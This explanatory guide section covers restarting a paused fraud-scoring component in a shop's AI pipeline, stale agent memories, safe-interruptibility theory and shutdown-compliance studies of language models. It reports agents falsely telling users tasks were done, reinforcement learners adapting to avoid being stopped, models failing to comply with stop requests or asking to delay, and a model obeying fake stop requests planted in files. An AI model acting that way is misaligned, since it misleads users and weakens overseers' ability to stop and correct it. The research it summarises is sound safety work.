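Agents that keep notes can continue working around a paused component after it returns. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a method in which a language model turns an agent's failures into general lessons, each with a cue for when to apply it, and software feeds them into the agent's next batch of tasks. With such a memory, the shop's decision model could keep taking order details from customers' messages after the retriever came back.

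In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly agents hold on to old habits. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, a field named "attendees" in one calendar is named "guests" in the other. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task, sometimes on the other version without warning. The service accepted calls in the old form but ignored the part it no longer recognised.

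| Agent's earlier experience | Success when the documentation leaves out what a value means | Success when the documentation is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63 percent | 88 to 100 percent |
| On the current version | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| On the other version | 23 percent | 26 to 49 percent |

In 347 of 348 failed runs, agents with complete documentation but outdated experience told the user that the task was done. Announcing the change barely helped. Checking the stored result after writing it helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

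Most of the six models were small and cheap, and Xu and colleagues changed tools rather than removing and restoring them, so the figures are only a rough guide to a restart. Still, they suggest the shop shouldn't rely on telling its agents that the scorer has returned. It is safer to bring the scorer back with the same field names, scale and threshold. If the repair changed any of these, the agents that use the scorer should start with fresh memories.

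Deleting the note that the retriever was down may not be enough. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best model answered only 55.2 percent of the test questions correctly, and models often found the newer information but acted on the older. The scenarios involve personal assistants, but the shop could have the same problem. A note that the retriever is back cancels the note that it was down, but not a second note to ask customers for the price. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that the system can mark dependent memories as invalid when new evidence arrives, while keeping the history. Without such a record, engineers can search for every note agents saved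 during the pause.

Prompts and people's habits also change during the pause. An engineer may have told the decision model to use the large-refund rule until 3 p.m., and the instruction could still be in the prompt a month later. A reviewer who kept a private list of suspicious accounts may continue to hold refunds for those accounts after the scorer returns.

### Learners that adapt to being stopped

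Components that learn from rewards can also adjust to being paused. Suppose the shop rewarded its scorer for each fraud it caught, and the manager paused it whenever it flagged more than 80 requests an hour. Since the scorer would earn no reward while paused, it could learn to flag fewer requests, including fraudulent ones.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formalizes this problem. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside are therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

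An agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions don't affect what it learns in the long run. It should end up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, rather than as an event in its surroundings:

behaviour = θ·I·(interruption policy) + (1 − θ·I)·(the agent's own policy)

I is 1 when someone presses the stop button and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy is what the agent must do when interrupted, such as walk back inside, and θ is the probability that the press takes effect.

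Whether the agent still learns the right thing depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the speed of learning and γ gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state. The robot's estimate for going outside therefore depends on the best action it could take there, carrying a box, even if a human has just made it walk back in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, a similar method, isn't safely interruptible because it uses the next action the agent actually takes, which may be forced, but a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

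One of the conditions, that the agent keep trying every action in every state, is awkward in practice. It means early stops can't all take effect, so θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log(t) at step t. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of stops after a million steps. A smaller c reduces that share but slows exploration. The shop could hardly accept ignored stops or slower exploration in a tool that sends money.

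### Learning from other agents' interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that a group of learners raises a further problem. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars are rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized slightly for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which delays both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Although nobody interrupts Bob's car, it learns from the interruptions to Adam's to follow too closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose to delays. Adam is then afraid to slow down when it snows.

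When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best behaviour to aim for. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged. Their definition has two conditions, which must hold no matter what triggers the interruptions or what the interruptions force the agents to do.

1. Stops can become fully reliable in the long run without preventing the agents from trying everything. In symbols, there is a sequence θ(t) that tends to 1 such that, for every state s, action a and time T, some later time t > T has s(t) = s and a(t) = a.
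2. What an agent learns from a given step doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are. In symbols, for every agent i out of m,

P(Qᵢ(t+1) = q | Q₁(t), …, Qₘ(t), s, a, θ) = P(Qᵢ(t+1) = q | Q₁(t), …, Qₘ(t), s, a)

Agents that see every other agent's actions can meet both conditions if they explore enough and their learning rule ignores θ, as Q-learning does. The reward and the next state depend on the combination of actions, so once an agent knows that combination, it doesn't matter whether the other agents chose their actions or an operator forced them.

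Agents that see only their own actions can fail even in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, but makes a random choice with probability ε. When the first agent plays 0, it gets the reward only if the second agent is not interrupted and randomly chooses 0. The probability of this is (ε/2)·(1 − θ), which depends on θ and so breaks the second condition. With ε = 0.2, playing 0 earns the reward 10 percent of the time without interruptions and 1 percent of the time when θ is 0.9. The first agent can't tell that interruptions are the cause, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

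The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the steps where one was. In the remaining steps, playing 0 is again rewarded 10 percent of the time.

Deleting interrupted episodes can itself introduce an error. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post, gives an example in which one action is worth 1/3 on average and another is worth 1/2, ignoring discounting. Whenever the first action turns out badly, someone interrupts, and the learner deletes the whole episode. The remaining episodes make the first action look worth 2/3, so the learner switches to it, which leads to more interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that interruptions depend only on the state and the actions, not the result. A manager who stops the scorer after a bad hour breaks that assumption. If engineers then deleted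 the bad hours, the scorer would train on a record that made its mistakes look rare.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results only for agents that fully observe the state and learn with a finite table of states and actions. They leave neural networks to later research and warn that a network may overfit to the situations interruptions push it into. Their definition also allows interruptions to make some situations more common than others, which can favour one stable pattern of behaviour over another.

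### What is known about language models

A language model with fixed weights learns nothing from a pause except what it saves in its notes. The theory becomes relevant when developers train the model on rewards from live work.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists safe interruptibility as one of only three proposals for controllable agents that have experimental support. The paper's own method trains agents to be neutral about when they stop. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and each time it can choose a shorter or a longer version. Its reward in round i is multiplied by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where a is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths on offer and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the longer game in all of the first four rounds gets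 a multiplier of 0.81 for choosing it again and 1.23 for choosing the shorter one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then play well.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests of two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, on questions where the model could give up some of its score to make a later stop more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the other. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results provide little evidence about agents doing real work.

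*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how more capable models respond to stop requests, inserting the requests into recorded tasks for seven models, 63,000 times in all. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the type of task. In some of these cases, the model had already verified the request's digital signature. In one such case, Kimi K3 asked to delay because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

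On one set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 always complied with stop requests when it could check the signature, but failed to comply with 23 percent of those sent as plain text. Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro also obeyed 26 of 32 fake stop requests planted in files. The shop should therefore sign its restart messages as well as its stop messages, since a fraudster would gain a lot from a fake note telling the decision model that the scorer was still off.

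### Testing the scorer and restoring its state

A repaired component should be tested on current inputs, because they may have changed since it was paused. Google warns that a model's quality declines if live data changes and the model isn't retrained. The shop may also have added products or changed its refund rules during the pause.

If engineers left the scorer running with its output ignored, they have its scores for every request. Suppose staff find 480 frauds during a day on the simple rule. A healthy scorer catches three-quarters of all frauds, so it should have flagged about 360 of these, assuming they are about as hard to spot as the rest. If it flagged only 240, it isn't ready to be brought back. As when they tested the rule, engineers should include frauds that were discovered later, along with any random sample that staff reviewed. They should also check that the scorer still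 flags about 6 percent of requests, so that staff can keep up.

Next, the engineers restore the scorer's settings, memory and unfinished work as they were before the pause. Some of this will be out of date: passwords may have expired, and a queued retry may refer to a request that staff have since settled. This is why Lu's shutdown procedure includes a review of saved state. Unfinished requests should go through the pipeline again from the beginning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models interrupted partway through their reasoning can behave unpredictably and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence.

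### Labelling the gap

Google Ads lets advertisers exclude outage data from Smart Bidding, which sets advertising bids using records of which clicks led to sales. Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021) gives the example of a website whose tracking breaks and underreports sales for three days. The advertiser can exclude those dates so that the system doesn't learn that the adverts stopped working. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* advises advertisers to do this as soon as they notice the problem, and to expect some fluctuation in performance anyway.

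The shop needs similar labels in at least four places. After a one-day pause, they might look like this:

| Stored data | What the pause left in it | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorer's training data | No usable scores, and verdicts only on requests that the rule chose | Label the day and keep it out of routine retraining |
| Score log for the credit-limit model | An empty day that stays in the 30-day window for a month | Score the stored requests now and mark the entries as late |
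| Agents' notes | Workarounds for the missing score | Delete them, along with any notes based on them |
| Records that set the alarm limits | A day with 91 percent approvals instead of 90 | Leave the day out of comparisons |

Scoring the missing day's 24,000 requests takes under seven hours at one second each. The finance team can then restart its nightly update with a complete log. But the retraining job shouldn't treat the late scores as normal ones. It assumes that staff saw every request with a high score, and they may not have looked at any of these.

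Labelling is better than deletion because deletion can cause bias. If the shop paused the scorer because of a new kind of fraud, the labelled day may contain the shop's only examples of that fraud.

### Clearing the backlog

Suppose the shop had no rule ready and sent every request to staff for four hours. The queue grew by 920 an hour, so 3,680 requests are now waiting on top of the usual 120.

InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* gives the formula for how long a backlog takes to clear:

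time to clear = backlog / (capacity − new arrivals)

Once the scorer is back, staff receive 60 flagged requests an hour and can review 20 more than that, so the backlog takes 3,680 / 20 = 184 hours to clear, or nearly eight days. If staff take requests in order, the last of the 3,800 customers waits about 47 hours, and everyone who joins the queue before the backlog clears also waits longer than usual.

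Running the backlog through the returned scorer first is much quicker. The scorer should flag about 6 percent, or 220 requests, which staff can clear in 11 hours. The other 3,460 go straight to the decision model. About 37 frauds among them will get through, at a cost of roughly $2,200, but the scorer normally misses frauds at that rate. To avoid that loss, the shop would have to keep thousands of honest customers waiting for days.

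Rescoring has to come after the test because it depends on the scorer working correctly. It also provides another check, since 3,680 ordinary requests should usually produce between about 190 and 250 flags. If they produce 400, engineers should hold the batch and find out why.

Several things can make the estimate wrong:

- Old requests take longer. InfoQ suggests multiplying the spare capacity by a measured factor such as 0.7, which would raise the 11 hours to about 16.
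- Customers who have waited for hours write again. In one case that InfoQ describes, an eight-minute outage of a payment service left a queue that kept growing for another 40 minutes, because the callers' retries had raised the load to 2.5 times normal. The shop should merge duplicate requests by order number before it counts the backlog.
- The catch-up work can overload other components, as Amazon Builders' Library's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* warns. If the shop releases the 3,460 requests over four hours, the decision model receives 1,805 an hour instead of 940.
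- There may be no spare capacity. If the shop switched to the simple rule instead of the scorer, for example, the backlog would never clear.

Amazon often sets old work aside to handle new work promptly, because its customers prefer to see fresh data first. If the shop did the same, the last of the 220 would wait 11 hours, compared with a maximum of about four and a quarter hours in a single queue taken in order.

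Rearranging the formula gives the longest time the shop could send everything to staff and still be back to normal within a day. That is about half an hour without rescoring (24 × 20 / 920) and nearly nine hours with it.

### Returning the traffic and removing the substitutes

In a planned restart, the shop can move requests from the simple rule back to the scorer in steps, such as 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent, and compare the scorer's results with the rule's before each increase. This is safer than letting a circuit breaker close automatically after a successful test call, because the call can succeed even when the scorer's answers are wrong.

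Each hour at 50 percent costs the shop $300 more in fraud than normal and brings staff 70 flagged requests, which leaves them time for only 10 reviews from any backlog. So if the scorer has passed its test on stored requests, a few hours at each step is probably enough. The engineers should keep the rule ready for at least another week, because the retraining job won't run on the new data until then.

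The shop also has to remove everything it added for the pause. If the rule keeps flagging requests alongside the scorer, staff could receive as many as 140 an hour. If the decision model's prompt still includes an instruction to use the rule, the model would ignore good scores. Other leftovers are harder to notice, such as retries left switched off, a breaker that someone is still holding open, or an alarm set to go off unless every score's source is "rule". The simplest protection is to start a list when the pause begins and record an owner and an end date for each temporary change. Once the shop has undone these changes, every new request should show "scorer" as its source.

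### When a pause should become a retirement

A long pause can turn into a retirement without anyone deciding on it. The people who know the component move on, its saved state goes out of date, and the substitute starts to seem normal. When the operator begins a pause, it should therefore set a date for deciding whether to bring the component back or retire it. This is especially important if an outside authority ordered the stop, as in June 2026, because the operator may not know when it will end.

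The shop should compare the repaired scorer with the substitute rule on current requests, regardless of the scorer's past record. Each extra fraud caught per hour saves $1,440 a day. A repaired scorer that catches 22 frauds an hour, well below its old 30, would still save $2,880 a day compared with the rule's 20. The shop should bring it back unless running it and adjusting the other components cost more than that. Retiring the scorer makes sense if it can't beat the rule, if its supplier has withdrawn it, or if a new model would do better for the same effort.

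Retiring the scorer means changing parts of the pipeline that the engineers deliberately left alone during the pause. They can retrain the decision model to work without a score, and the finance team has to rebuild its credit-limit model on other data. Engineers then revoke the scorer's access and block restarts. They should keep its old scores and version numbers as long as any model or customer decision still depends on them.
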